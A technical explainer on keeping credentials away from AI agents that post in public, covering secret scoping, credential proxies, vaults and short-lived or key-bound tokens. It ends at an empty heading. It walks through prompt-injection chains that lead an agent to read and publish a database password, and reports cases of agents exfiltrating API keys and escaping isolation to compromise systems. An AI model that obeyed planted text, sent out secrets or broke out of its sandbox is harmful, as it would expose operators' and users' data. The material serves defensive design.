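# Preventing AI agents that post publicly from leaking credentials: secret scoping, output filtering and audit logging

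## How an agent that posts in public can leak a credential

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using software tools to take actions such as reading a page, running a command or posting a comment. The result of each action feeds into the next. Many agents now write publicly on forums, in code repositories and on social platforms. To do this, they need credentials, which are strings such as API keys, access tokens and passwords that grant access to whoever holds them. If a credential appears in a public post, anyone who reads the post can use it.

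Sometimes an agent leaks a credential because an outsider tricks it, and sometimes because it makes a mistake. Careful training of the model makes both less likely but doesn't eliminate either. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the software around the model, which determines where the credentials are and what happens to a draft before it is published.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's loop into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. It may then retrieve background documents, and it may reason about a plan. Next, the model writes a tool call, which is a short text naming a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result returns to the model as an observation before the loop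 begins again. The model only produces text, so anything that reaches a file, database or website passes through the software that executes the calls, and that software can block them.

Everything the model works from has to fit in its context window, the text it sees at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text, not access tokens) for one call to the model, including both input and output. It notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that a new message in a conversation goes to the model along with the earlier messages and tool calls. A password that a tool returned at the twelfth call is therefore still in the context window when the model writes a public comment at the ninetieth, unless the software has removed it.

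### An agent that answers issues

Suppose a small software project runs an agent on its public code repository. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a question). The agent reads each new issue, looks through the code, searches a database of crash reports from users' machines, and posts a comment with a diagnosis. It needs three credentials to do this.

| Credential | What the agent needs it for | What a stranger could do with a copy |
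|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Sending calls to the language model | Run other calls at the project's expense |
| Posting token | Publishing comments on issues | Post under the agent's name, and more if the token allows more |
| Database password | Looking up crash reports | Read users' data, and perhaps alter it |

None of the three strings is tied to a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compares uniformly protected information to diamonds kept in one vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

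*Under the hood*, GitHub's account of how it runs agents on repositories, describes the defaults in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. Everything runs in one trust domain, and tokens and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. An agent that the project installs there without further precautions can read all three credentials, even if the issue it is working on doesn't require them.

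### Why some step will go wrong

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. It is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes both the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection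 as fully as developers can mitigate SQL injection.

Developers label the parts of the context window by source, such as the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of those labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. When a passage had the style of one source but the label of another, the activations matched the style, not the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. Labels, delimiters and written warnings are still worth having, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language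 Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In a preprint without peer review, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention, though their argument exempts checks that run outside it.

The issue agent is harder to defend than most, because an honest bug report is full of instructions to open a file, run a test or look at an error. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent, meaning that the agent is allowed to let what it reads shape what it does. They found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks, and that many defences score well by suppressing input that the task needs. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

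Better models help, and David C recommends several techniques that make injection harder, but an agent that meets many injected instructions can still follow some of them. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts made over seventeen days in January and February 2026 on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. It classes 18.28 per cent of them as harmful in some way, though a loose "manipulative" category may inflate that figure, as the study notes. Explicitly malicious posts, a narrower class that includes attempts to harvest credentials, made up 1.48 per cent. A code repository may well see fewer such posts than a lightly moderated network does. Still, an agent that met three hundred planted instructions in a year and resisted 99 per cent of them would follow about three, any one of which could be enough to make it publish a password.

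*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a third-party program. It argues that security rules should be enforced outside the model. A designer who accepts this assumes that some reasoning step will be compromised, meaning that the model will choose an action that serves an attacker or results from an error instead of serving the operator's task. The designer then has to decide how much that one step can reach.

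### From planted text to a stranger's login

In the issue agent, a leak of the database password could run as follows.

1. A stranger opens an issue that reads like a bug report and contains a planted instruction. The agent loads it into the context window. A filter on incoming text may catch some of these, but the project cannot turn strangers away altogether, since their reports are the reason the agent exists.
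2. The model follows the planted text and writes a tool call to read a configuration file. This is the compromised reasoning step. The leak ends here if the file tool has no access to that file.
3. The tool returns the file's contents, and the password enters the context window. The leak ends here if the file never contained a password, because some other process logs in to the database on the agent's behalf.
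4. The model drafts a comment with the password in it. Had it tried to send the password to an unknown server, a network rule could have blocked the connection. The comment is bound for the platform where the agent is supposed to post, so that rule lets it through.
5. The posting tool publishes the comment. A check between draft and publication is the last chance to keep the string private.
6. Somebody copies it, perhaps the person who planted the instruction and perhaps a passer-by. From this point the maintainers are in a race: they have to notice, and revoke the password before anyone tries it.
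7. The copier logs in to the database. The attempt fails if the password has expired or works only from the project's own machines. If it succeeds, the damage depends on what the password opens, and a good log at least tells the maintainers what the stranger took.

GitHub warns that an injected agent with access to command-line tools can leak credentials by the same route, searching files and logs for them and then encoding them in public issues, pull requests and comments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in which data left by a different route. Text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read sensitive information such as API keys and send it out inside a routine network lookup. The product required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it let one diagnostic command run without approval on the false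 assumption that the command could not carry data.

Every action in the seven steps used authority that the maintainers had given the agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same pattern in a program with no AI. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to do, and the billing information was lost.

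Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using for which purpose. He also observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the permission. A project makes the same kind of change when it gives a database password to an agent that previously only read and answered issues. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output with the user's authority, which did not extend to the billing file.

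That remedy works because a programmer can decide, line by line, which authority applies. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because nothing in the context window reliably keeps the two sources apart. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can comment on the repository but cannot query the crash database, so the rule, applied strictly, would deny the agent the database whenever it reads a stranger's issue. That would make the agent much less useful, so much of the design work is finding a tolerable compromise between restricting the agent and keeping it useful.

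### Leaks that nobody planned

The agent can post the same comment without any planted text. Suppose an honest user reports a crash, the agent queries the database, and the connection fails with an error message that includes the password. The model pastes the whole message into its reply because error messages usually help people debug.

An agent that leaks a credential by accident tends to post it unchanged, so a filter that searches for text resembling a key has a fair chance of catching it. An attacker who injects instructions can have the agent disguise the credential, and knows where to look for it afterwards. A filter that works well against accidents may therefore do much worse against injection. Keeping the credential away from the agent protects against both.

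*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements whether a forbidden action arises from outside manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. It gives the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 as its example of agents themselves exploiting the systems around them. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced model-level safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. A defence that looks only for attackers' text would have had nothing to detect in the error-message case, and perhaps little in this one.

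### The post is itself a way out

Egress is any traffic that leaves an environment. The usual advice is to block all egress that a program does not need, but the issue agent needs egress to post in public.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program does not pass the data on. Cutting the program off from all other programs would suffice, but Lampson called that rule quite impractical. He sorted the remaining escape routes into storage that others can read, covert channels that nobody intended for communication (such as the program's effect on the system's load), and legitimate channels that the program uses in its ordinary work. His example of a legitimate channel was the bill, which the program's owner must receive and in which the program can encode data. Restricting the form of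 the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures.

A public comment can leak data in the same way as Lampson's bill, but it holds far more. A key of forty random letters and digits contains about 240 bits. At ten bits per bill, the program would need twenty-four bills to leak the key, whereas a comment can hold it in one line and still have room for a helpful answer. The maintainers can narrow the channel, for instance by limiting the length of comments or by letting the agent choose only among fixed replies, but they cannot close it if the agent is to keep answering issues.

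Publication is also hard to undo, because the maintainers can delete the comment but not other people's copies. The 10a Labs researchers collected and analysed their 228,684 Moltbook posts in two days through the platform's API. They promised in *When Agents Talk* to destroy any sensitive data collected incidentally, but a malicious collector would make no such promise. Once a credential has been published, the maintainers' only dependable remedy is to invalidate it, which is why its lifetime matters. Saltzer and Schroeder already mention passwords that expire or work only a limited number of times, so that a compromised one is useful only briefly.

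Lampson also noticed that a program that does its job badly produces visibly wrong output, but one that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it. The issue agent's comment is public, but if it answers the question well, the maintainers may have no reason to reread it.

### Layers, and the principles under them

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, and an agent's defences rely mainly on two of them. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They proposed it primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Under this principle, the issue agent would have a database password that only lets it read crash reports.

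"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines complete mediation as the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper adds that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents make that difficult because a request to read a file arrives under the agent's identity whether the maintainers' task or a stranger's text prompted it. A checkpoint outside the model can still restrict what the agent may request, but it usually cannot determine whose instructions prompted the request.

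*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles each violated. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, which is the problem Lampson described. At least six involved excess privilege, and three involved a request that escaped checking. The paper uses a chosen set of attacks, so the counts indicate what kinds of failure occur but are weak evidence of how often they occur.

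Since any single safeguard can fail, designers use several together, an approach called defence in depth. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *defense-in-depth* is a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. The Center for Internet Security's *Defense-in-Depth* gives the purpose as redundancy in case one mechanism fails.

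For an agent that posts in public, the layers are these:

- Secret scoping decides which component can hold a credential, and for what actions, data and length of time it is valid.
- A credential proxy, a trusted process outside the agent's environment, adds the credential to an approved request so that the agent never holds it.
- Egress control restricts the agent's network traffic, usually to an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or operations that the operator permits.
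- Staged publishing has the agent write each proposed post to a buffer, from which a separate component checks and publishes it.
- Redaction finds and removes secret-looking strings before a post goes out or a log goes into storage.
- Monitoring watches for signs of a leak, among them any appearance or use of a honeytoken, a fake credential that the operator planted for the purpose.
- An audit log, kept outside the agent's control, records actions so that the maintainers can reconstruct what happened.

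GitHub builds its own system on the same plan and intends each layer to limit the impact of failures in the layers above it. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. A network rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets an issue, so it still applies when a planted instruction misleads the model. But if a second language model reviews the drafts, text that misled the first may also mislead the second.

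## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The issue agent cannot publish a database password if neither the model nor any program it starts can obtain that password. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* applies this rule to the company's sandboxes, the restricted environments in which an agent's code runs. No user, model or attacker can leak credentials from a sandbox that never contained them. The issue agent still has to query the database and post comments, so another program must hold the credentials and use them on its behalf.

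### Where credentials usually sit

Developers tend to leave credentials where programs can easily find them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes the defences of a fleet of healthcare agents, reports that an audit found keys in shell start-up files, configuration files that every account on the machine could read, and settings files inside the agents' workspaces. An agent that can run commands can usually read all of these.

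Some keys are in the prompt because a developer wrote them into the standing instructions or a user pasted them into the chat. The model can then repeat them in anything it writes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where further copies build up.

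Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Many command-line tools read their keys from these variables, so developers set the same ones for the agent. OpenAI warns users of its hosted sandboxes that agent-generated code can read values set this way.

Configuration files stay on disk, where the agent can read any file that its user account can read. Making a folder read-only does not protect the secrets in it, because a thief only needs to read them. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment gives this warning about code folders. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the Apache Magpie software project, states that its four layers of defence do not stop an attacker who knows that the project folder contains a secret, because the agent's own file-reading tool will bring the secret into the context window. Such secrets are common. GitGuardian,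 a company that sells secret detection, counted about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024, according to Kenney and colleagues, though a match does not prove that the credential still worked.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included instructions to steal a cloud credentials file. The model sent out the file's contents in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft.

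### Why cleaning one process is not enough

Deleting a credential from the agent's environment variables before it starts doesn't remove it from other processes (running programs). On Linux, each process gets its own copy of the variables when it starts, and changing one copy doesn't affect the others. Suppose the maintainers write a launcher, a small program that reads all three credentials and then starts the agent without the database password. The launcher is still running alongside the agent, and it still has the password.

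The agent can often read the launcher's copy of a credential. Linux exposes each running process's starting environment variables through files in the /proc directory, and generally lets other processes under the same user account read them. With the right permissions, a process can also read another's memory. GitHub lists /proc among the places where a prompt-injected agent with command-line tools can discover credentials.

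A program that the agent starts inherits the agent's environment variables, including any credentials in them, and may open credential files that the agent never touches. Apache Magpie therefore starts the agent through a wrapper that removes variables with credential-like names, and adds a file sandbox that stops the agent's shell commands from reading files outside the project.

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex cloud, the company's hosted coding service, makes secrets available only to set-up scripts and removes them before the agent starts work. Ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, so a key entered as one is not protected this way. The method suits a password for downloading a private software package during set-up. It cannot protect the issue agent's database password, which some program needs while the agent is working.

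That program should therefore run behind a boundary that the operating system enforces. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the process list and the network. If the launcher and the agent run in separate containers, the agent normally cannot see the launcher's process. Containers on one machine still share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and Anthropic notes that a flaw in it could allow code to escape. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it has its own kernel, and the overhead can be small. Firecracker, a lightweight design, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

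### The credential proxy, step by step

Once the credentials are behind a boundary, a credential proxy lets the agent use them without receiving them. When the issue agent looks up a crash report, the exchange could go as follows.

1. **The agent names a service.** It writes a tool call that names the crash database and the report it wants. The call contains no password, and neither does anything else in the agent's container.
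2. **The proxy checks the destination.** It confirms which session sent the request and whether that session can use the database. The database's address comes from the proxy's own configuration, so the agent cannot have the password sent to some other server.
3. **The proxy adds the credential.** It fetches the password from a vault, a store built for secrets, and uses it to log in.
4. **The proxy sends the request.** The connection should be encrypted, and if the server redirects the request elsewhere, the proxy should not send the credential along with it.
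5. **The proxy strips credentials from the reply.** It then passes the crash report to the agent.

Removing credentials from the reply protects against accidental leaks when a failed connection returns an error message containing the password. Docker's *Manage credentials*, which covers the company's sandboxes for agents, describes a filter that does this for one kind of stored secret. After the proxy inserts the secret into a request, it searches the reply for the exact value and three common encodings of it, and masks any match. Docker says this "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden", since a service could, for example, split the value across separate fields.

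Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it cannot add a credential to it. Anthropic describes two solutions. With a custom tool, a service outside the agent's boundary makes the authenticated request, and the agent sees only the tool. With traffic forwarding, the proxy decrypts the agent's web requests, adds the credential and encrypts them again. Forwarding works for any web service without new code, but the agent's environment has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The crash database probably needs a custom tool, because databases often use their own protocols instead of web requests.

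When a proxy forwards requests, programs that won't start without a key are usually given a placeholder, a meaningless string that the proxy later replaces with the real key. Docker replaces the placeholder only in chosen request headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web request, and never in the body. The text of a public comment travels in the body, so if the proxy replaced placeholders there too, a prompt-injected agent could write the placeholder into a comment, and the published comment would contain the real key.

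### GitHub's secret-free container

GitHub's design of March 2026 aims to give agents no access to secrets. The agent runs in its own container, and a firewall in a second container controls its internet access. A third container, the API proxy, holds the keys for the language model and relays the agent's calls to the model. A fourth contains a gateway that starts the tool servers and has exclusive access to their credentials. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

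If the project installed the issue agent this way, the model API key would be in the API proxy and the database password would be behind the gateway. The agent also couldn't reach the posting token, because GitHub buffers the agent's proposed posts and publishes them in a later stage.

Files are harder to separate, because a coding agent needs the machine's compilers, interpreters and scripts. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. Reinstalling these programs inside the container would duplicate set-up work and require the firewall to allow more destinations. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system's reference documentation, adds that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and break if simply put in a container. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to the machine's file system and covers selected paths with empty directories,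 so the agent can run the installed programs but can't read the hidden files.

This approach depends on somebody listing every path that needs hiding, so a credential in an overlooked place stays readable. GitHub's two descriptions of the system also differ. The reference documentation describes a more permissive mode, in which the agent has read-only access to a limited set of system directories but can read and write the machine's home directory. Many tools keep their credentials there, so maintainers who adopt the system should check what their own version hides.

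These protections also depend on the components that enforce the separation. GitHub says its guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent's container, but may fail if the firewall, the gateway, the container software or the kernel has a vulnerability. GitHub's March article describes the design but gives no measurements of how often it prevents a leak.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs compare

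Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement for its hosted agent service. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in the early version, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that got the model to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but decided not to rely on that alone, because a narrow token is safe only if the model cannot find a harmful use for it, and models keep getting more capable. Instead, it made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

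Anthropic kept credentials out of the agent's reach in two ways. For most tools, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. For code repositories, the system uses an access token to clone the repository during set-up and builds the token into the saved connection, so the agent can push and pull changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where this token is stored. If it were in an ordinary git configuration file, code in the sandbox could read it.

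Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a cleaner way to separate Claude Code from the real GitHub token. The git program in the sandbox holds only a special-purpose credential for a proxy. The proxy verifies this credential, checks that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the token. Someone who found the special-purpose credential in a public comment could not log in to GitHub with it, but might be able to use it if they could also reach the proxy.

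Both companies also sell vaults that work with placeholders, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* and OpenAI's vault documentation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy can send the real key | Domains that the developer allows, with an optional "unrestricted" setting | Exact host names that the developer lists, over encrypted connections only |
| What happens when the developer replaces a key | Running sessions use the new key on their next call | Only new sessions use the new key |
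| Where placeholders work | Most command-line tools that send their key in a web request | Web requests from sandboxes that OpenAI hosts |

Anthropic warns that with the unrestricted setting, only the sandbox's network policy limits where the secret can go. OpenAI keeps two lists, one of hosts that the sandbox can contact and another of hosts that can receive the secret. Separate lists are useful to the issue agent because it may need to download software from a site that should not receive its posting token. Anthropic's product is better when maintainers need to change a key quickly. With either product, changing a credential in the vault does not revoke the original. OpenAI states that deleting a stored credential does not cancel the original with the service that issued it, or stop a running session.

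Placeholders fail when a program has to compute something from the secret, as when a service requires a digital signature on each request. OpenAI recommends keeping such a credential in the developer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the whole operation. Docker handles one common case, the SSH keys developers use to log in remotely and sign code. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures from a program on the host machine that holds the private key, but they cannot read the key.

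Some credentials remain inside the agent's sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code generated by the agent can read the key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service. That key permits only the connection, so a leaked copy would be of limited use. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a restricted token for the session, which Anthropic says it can revoke separately. An agent described as having no secrets may therefore still hold a credential that its designers accept could leak.

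### A test of one vault

The companies' pages describe how their systems should behave, but published tests are scarce. Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault in September 2026, but the sample was small and all five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product.

Their paper divides the exposure of a credential into five stages:

- **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret into a prompt, file or tool definition.
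- **Propagation:** software copies it into the model's context, conversation history, logs and memory.
- **Trigger:** a planted instruction or a model error leads to a request to disclose or misuse it.
- **Execution:** the credential's broad permissions let the harmful action succeed.
- **Persistence:** a long-lived credential keeps working for anyone who has a copy, outside the agent and the company's controls.

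They argue that a vault can eliminate introduction and propagation, because the secret never enters anything the model or its code can read. Execution and persistence need other defences. An agent that holds no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation.

In Corvic's product, the agent's code receives the names of connectors, which are stored records that each contain a service's address and credential. Two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, used 16 probes with expected results fixed in advance. Five probes checked whether the vault supplied the credential only to the right host. Two each covered the process environment, the file system, the visibility of the credential to the running code, disclosure to other sites, and the cloud services that give credentials to programs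 on a machine. The last probe checked that an authorised request worked.

All 16 tests passed. As a positive control, the code sent GitHub a request without supplying a credential, and GitHub accepted it as authenticated. This showed that the leak tests had not passed only because the sandbox had no working connection. For the negative controls, the code contacted three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's API also rejected a request as unauthenticated, as expected, because the agent had no connector for it. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables matched a known credential pattern, and none of the 12 credential file locations checked existed.

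The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The service therefore returned an error that the key was missing. The 16 out of 16 score covers security and not whether connections work, so this failure does not lower it. Nothing leaked, but the evidence of successful authentication comes only from the GitHub connector.

The study is best read as a check that the basic mechanism worked in one configuration. It used test code and did not try to mislead a model with planted text. Its environment probes examined the test program's own variables, and the paper lists none that looked in neighbouring processes, where a launcher's copy of a credential might remain. The study also did not test redirects or a destination that an attacker had taken over. The paper acknowledges that 16 probes are too few to estimate how common failures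 are.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of one to five.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
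| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgements, not experimental results. The score for excessive permissions barely changed, because a token that can write to a repository can still do so after it is moved into a vault. The paper names prompt injection as the other threat whose score changed least, but in its own table misconfiguration fell by three points and injection by thirteen. Injection still has the second-highest score after the change, since planted text can still influence which action the agent chooses.

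### Using a credential without holding it

*Caging the Agents* explains that an attacker who takes over an agent behind a credential proxy gains access to the proxy's interface but not to the raw credentials. The attacker cannot steal the key and use it later from their own computer, and the maintainers can cut off the session.

While its session lasts, though, a prompt-injected issue agent could ask the proxy for crash reports unrelated to the current issue and copy users' data into its comment. The database password would stay secret, but a filter that removes credentials from replies would find none, because the reply contains only the data the agent requested.

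The proxy can refuse some of these requests. The healthcare system's proxy limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests, and Anthropic's git proxy checks the branch. But a proxy, like Hardy's compiler, cannot determine whose purpose a permitted request serves.

The model API key has the same problem. GitHub warns that its API proxy does not authenticate individual callers inside the agent's container. Any code running there may be able to call the model, so a planted program could run up the project's bill without seeing the key.

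A proxy may also have to reject credentials that it did not supply. Anthropic describes a case in which a malicious file gave Claude Cowork an attacker's API key, and the agent used it to upload a user's files to the attacker's account at an approved address. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that allows only requests with the session's own token.

### The proxy as a target

Putting many credentials in one place makes that place worth attacking. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that pass requests from agents to language model providers. Such a router attaches the provider's credential to each request and handles every prompt, reply, tool input and tool output in plain text. The agent cannot tell whether the router returned the provider's reply unchanged, so someone who controls the router could insert a tool call and the agent would execute it.

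LiteLLM, one of the ready-made proxies that Anthropic's guide suggests, suffered such an attack in March 2026. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that two releases of the package, which had over 95 million downloads a month, contained code that sent SSH keys, cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords to an attacker's server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* found malicious code in the gateway's proxy file in both releases, and said that an attacker may have published them through a maintainer's compromised account. Anyone who ran either release may have exposed the keys they were using the proxy to protect.

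Hosted stores carry the same risk. Kenney and colleagues cite the case of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company detected unauthorised access to secrets belonging to its users' applications and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Its disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

Anthropic recommends mature components over custom ones, because its virtual machines and system-call filters held up while its own allowlist proxy failed. That is sensible, but LiteLLM's wide use did not protect people who installed a malicious release. Maintainers can also limit the damage by dividing the credentials. The healthcare design keeps all of an agent's keys in one proxy, so a single break-in would expose them all. The open-source agent platform described in *Agyn* (2026) gives each secret only to the container that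 needs it, usually the one for a particular tool.

For the issue agent, this would mean running the model proxy and the database tool in separate containers. A malicious release of the model proxy could then steal the model API key but not the database password, though it could still read any crash reports the agent included in its prompts.

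## Limiting what the agent can read and what each credential allows

A credential kept behind a proxy can still leak through a malicious release, a forgotten copy on disk or an error message. The harm depends on what the maintainers allowed that credential to do. Narrowing its permissions in advance can greatly limit what a thief can do with it, though it doesn't make a leak less likely. Maintainers also need to limit what the agent can read, because it can publish private data without leaking any credential.

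### Five ways to narrow a credential

A credential's scope has five dimensions, though not every service lets the maintainers adjust all of them.

- Operation is what the credential lets its user do, such as reading, commenting or deleting.
- Resource is the data it covers, for example one repository or every repository in an organisation.
- Audience is the service that should accept it. A token for the crash database should fail everywhere else.
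- Lifetime is how long it works.
- Holder is who can use it. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone with a copy. Others work only for a program that also has a particular private key, or that connects from a particular address.

Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes a tool that takes a stolen GitHub token, finds every repository the token can open and adds a small workflow (an automated job) to each. The workflow prints the repository's secrets into a log, which the attacker downloads. Wiz Research, which named the campaign Gheist, recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. A token that could only comment on issues could not have added the workflow, and a token limited to one repository would have put only that repository's secrets at risk.

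GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends giving the agent read-only permissions and leaving all write operations to separate jobs. Maintainers can assign a different token to each kind of output, so the token used to post comments doesn't also need permission to open pull requests.

### Tokens that expire and tokens that need a key

A short lifetime protects against people who find a token after it has expired, such as someone searching an archive of old posts. It protects less against automated theft. If a token lasts an hour and the agent publishes it ten minutes after receiving it, a thief has fifty minutes to use it. Help Net Security reports that in some organisations the Gheist tool went through the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes and cloned private repositories before planting its workflow.

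Short-lived tokens also need a source of replacements. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines one, called token exchange. It extends OAuth 2.0, the common framework for giving a program limited access to a service. For the issue agent, an exchange would go like this:

1. A trusted program outside the agent's container, such as the credential proxy, sends a token it already holds to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. It names the service it wants to reach and the operations it needs.
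2. The server checks the token and consults its own policy on what this program can have.
3. The server returns a new token, usually with a short lifetime, for that service and those operations.
4. The program uses the new token for the job and then discards it.

The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the protection depends on the server's policy. The exchange doesn't cancel the original token either. If the agent can read the original, it can leak it, and a thief could then use it directly or keep exchanging it for new tokens.

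A leaked token is less dangerous if using it also requires a private key. RFC 9449, from 2023, defines a method for this called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one, which the authorisation server ties to the token. With each request, the program sends the token and a fresh proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token, so it rejects requests from someone who has copied only the token from a public comment.

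If the agent published a token with a recent proof, a stranger might be able to reuse the pair for the same method and address until the proof expired. A service can prevent this by recording each proof's identifier and rejecting repeats. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a stolen proof for posting a comment would work with different text. The private key has to stay outside the agent's container, because code that can read the key can sign any number of proofs. Both the program and the service must support DPoP, so the maintainers can't use it with a platform that accepts only bearer tokens.

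### The issue agent's credentials before and after

The table below applies these limits to the three credentials. The settings are illustrative.

| Credential | What it allows | What a stranger could do if the agent posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key, before | Every model in the project's account, with no budget and no expiry | Run up a bill until somebody noticed |
| Model API key, after | One model, with a small daily budget, from the proxy's address only | Nothing from another address |
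| Posting token, before | Reading and writing every repository that a maintainer can open, for a year | Copy private code, alter public code and plant workflows that collect more secrets |
| Posting token, after | Writing to issues in one repository, for an hour | Post comments and close issues under the agent's name until the hour ended |
| Database password, before | Reading and altering every table | Copy or destroy users' data |
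| Database password, after | Reading one restricted view, from the database tool's container only | Nothing from outside that container |

A view is a saved query that shows only chosen parts of a database. Here it would show the software version, the error type and where the code crashed, but not names, addresses or file contents.

The posting token is still the most useful of the three credentials to a stranger. GitHub's permission for writing to issues covers more than comments, so the maintainers cannot limit the token to what the agent does. If GitHub supported DPoP, the stranger could do nothing with the token alone.

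Address restrictions stop strangers from using a credential elsewhere on the internet, but they don't restrict the agent, whose requests already come through the approved proxy. The agent's permissions therefore have to be narrow enough to limit the damage if an attacker controls its session. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* similarly advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a planted instruction can cause anything that a user's prompt can.

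### GitLost, a leak without a credential

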